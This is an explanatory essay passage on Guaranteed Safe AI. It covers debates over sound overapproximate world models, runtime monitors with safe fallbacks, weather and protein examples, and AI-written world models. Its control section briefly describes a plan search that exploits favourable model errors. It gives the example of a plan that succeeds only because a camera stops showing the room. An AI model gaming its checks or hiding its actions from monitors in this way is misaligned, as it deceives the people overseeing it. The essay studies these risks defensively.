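Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, thinks such guarantees are out of reach for the most serious threats. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, quotes and replies to his objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a model, which is always a simplified and uncertain version of the world. He adds that applying the proof to a real situation would require very detailed measurements of the initial conditions. He cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers formally verified its software but had no proof that it would land safely. He also expects AI to help with proving theorems much sooner than with modelling the world, which he considers harder.

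Ammann replies that a safety model needs true bounds but not exact predictions. For example, a model can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. It allows everything that can happen, and usually some things that cannot.

For example, no single cooling constant r fitted the cup of coffee that started at 186 °F, but the program could let r vary from minute to minute between 0.024 and 0.063, the range that the readings implied. It would then predict 140 to 166 °F at minute 8 and 77 to 107 °F at minute 48. The measured temperatures, 156 and 104 °F, fall within these ranges. The predictions are vague, but they are enough to guarantee that the coffee will be below 170 °F after eight minutes, provided that r stays within its range. A lid on the cup could push r below 0.024. The guarantee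 therefore depends on the range covering everything that might happen to the coffee, and being able to read the program does not ensure that it does.

These bounds can also cover uncertainty about the starting conditions, so Ammann does not think complete measurements are necessary. As a second defence, she proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches control to a simpler, safer program when they don't match. With this backup, the verifier only needs to prove that the system will remain recoverable for the next few steps. Her example of a useful simplification is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, although nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's errors.

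Ammann limits her claim to fields that scientists understand well and that are "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", such as power grids and supply chains. One commenter, who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, still called it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible. The commenter liked the idea of a monitor but said it would be unnecessary for anyone who really had a guarantee.

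### Bounds on heat and on viruses

Weather is chaotic, so it lies outside the fields Ammann has in mind. But electricity demand depends on temperature, and wind and solar power depend on the weather. A model used to guarantee the safety of a power grid would therefore need some bound on the weather, and a physics ensemble is the natural source for one.

About two in five of the heat records set in 2022 were above every member of the raw physics ensemble, which is a warning against treating an ensemble's range as a bound. ECMWF does not present the range that way, and all 50 members of even a perfect ensemble would be below the actual temperature about one time in 51. Judging forecasts only on days with extreme weather can also make good forecasts look bad, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. But this does not excuse a bound that fails on those days, because a bound should hold every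 day.

A wider range would miss fewer records but raise more false alarms. At the extreme, a forecast that London will stay below 60 °C is almost certain to be right but doesn't help the people who run the grid. The learned ensembles missed some records too, so false bounds are not unique to physics code, but readable code does not prevent them. An ensemble varies the things its developers know to be uncertain, so it can't account for a rule that is wrong in a way nobody suspects, as the old rule for polar clouds was.

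A monitor would have helped little in London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature rose above anything the physics ensemble had forecast 12 hours earlier. It would have raised the alarm as the heat arrived, too late for many decisions about power supply. Weather centres already make a similar check during data assimilation, when they compare each short forecast with new observations. The comparison works equally well for a learned model, so this part of Ammann's defence does not depend on the model being readable.

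The case for readable physics is stronger where an action would take the world beyond past experience. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of an agent that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, with its proposals checked against a model of how the climate responds to intervention. Given the results of AIMIP's warming test, a learned model would be a poor choice for this, but nobody can prove a bound on the physics models' errors either.

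Ammann's biological example is a test of whether a virus can infect people. The checking program would model whether any pairing of a protein the virus makes with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus would pass. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious bound.

To clear a virus, the program has to establish that proteins do not interact, which current predictors do poorly. When AlphaFold 3 leaves a molecule in a site that can no longer hold it, the error would only cause a false alarm here, but the networks also miss real binding sites on unfamiliar viral enzymes. Molecular dynamics simulations might not run long enough to capture a slow change of shape that lets two proteins bind. Checking a virus's 20 proteins against 3,000 human surface proteins would also require simulating 60,000 pairs.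 Ammann herself says the full scheme is too hard for current methods.

### How far the two fields generalise

Weather and protein folding have unusually large amounts of data, and clear scores that let developers quickly see whether a change helped. An AI that plans in the wider world would have to predict many things with neither advantage, such as how a company will respond to a new law. The networks' lead shrinks when data are scarce, as with RNA.

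Both fields are also famous because learned models outperformed physics-based simulation there. If simulation did much worse than learned models in two fields out of ten and about as well in the other eight, those two would get most of the attention, and anyone who judged by them would overestimate how much accuracy is usually lost by using readable models. The results on drug binding and RNA reduce this bias a little, but they come from the same science as AlphaFold.

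These two cases are also biased in the other direction, because weather and molecules have excellent theories, and governments have paid for decades of work on weather code. Nobody has equations of comparable quality for most human affairs, so a readable model of them might do far worse against a network than the IFS does. Nobody has measured that gap, because there is hardly any theory-derived code to compare with a network.

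Perhaps the largest difference is that neither field involves a system that might mislead the people who oversee it. The weather does not respond to forecasts, and GraphCast has no goal that a wrong map would serve. In ARC's vault, a search program chooses among plans by their predicted results, so it tends to pick plans whose predictions are too favourable. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve, the plan that looks best will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. RMSE and GDT_TS measure errors on cases that were not selected in this way, so they do not show how a model performs under such a search.

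A search can also exploit errors in readable code, but a person reading the code might notice that a plan works only because the camera stops showing the room. The closest evidence comes from the tests with deliberately damaged proteins and binding sites. AlphaFold 3's predictions mostly failed to reflect the damage, while simulations of some of the binding sites did reflect it. For developers who want a model whose errors a search can't easily exploit, these tests are more relevant than CASP averages, though there are far fewer of them.

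### World models written by AI

Readable models have been hard to produce partly because writing them takes so much labour, but AI is quickly reducing that labour. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme that Dalrymple launched, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a task estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. AI agents have also translated a whole ocean model into a modern programming language.

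In both cases the agents had an existing program to copy. There is no such program for a better theory of clouds, and much of the accuracy gap comes from missing theory and limited computing power, which faster coding does not fix. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having language models write world models as probabilistic programs, code that includes its own uncertainty. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

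Somebody also has to read the result. At 200 lines an hour, checking a million lines takes 5,000 hours, or about three working years, and agents could rewrite the whole program many times in that time. The IFS has grown over decades, and someone knows why many of its parts are there, but there might be no such person for code written by many agents.

Ammann therefore wants people to read less of the code. Agents would write it together with a proof that it meets its specification, a small trusted program would check the proof, and people would concentrate on the specification and the assumptions. This suits software, where a specification can often state exactly what a program should do. In a model of the physical world, the assumptions include the physics. A proof could have shown that the IFS applied its rule about water and ice correctly, but the rule was wrong, and satellite observations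 were needed to reveal the error.

*Research Agenda*, a 2025 proposal for building standalone world models, is more ambitious. It calls for a process that produces an entire world model in a symbolic language such as Python. The process could use any learning method, including neural networks, as long as its output is symbolic. The proposal relies on compression because the shortest description of a large body of data should define each concept once and build complicated concepts from simpler ones, in steps small enough for a person to follow. A neural network would be a long description because every parameter would have to be written out.

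Reading the result would still be hard. The proposal compares it to understanding "a vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook. It draws on research by John Wentworth, who doubts that named variables make a model readable but thinks the world may have natural concepts that different minds would share. The proposal optimistically estimates that the work would take three to five years, although one of its three main parts, sorting raw data into suitable sets, has no detailed plan yet. If the proposal is right, a readable model about as accurate as AlphaFold should be possible, though nobody has found one and few people have looked with modern tools.

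The British programme could have produced better evidence on physical systems, but it has dropped a planned second round of projects on them and now concentrates on cybersecurity, according to the *Safeguarded AI* web page of ARIA, the agency that funds it with £59 million. First-round projects, including one on drug supply chains, will run to their planned end. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the models. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple had already said that he expected general AI systems to gain many of the abilities the programme had planned to train specially.

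The programme had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified checks, but Ammann now thinks this is unlikely to come in time. This also bears on ARC's third premise, because without such a consensus, a developer who accepts a less accurate world model so that people can read it has to compete with others who do not.
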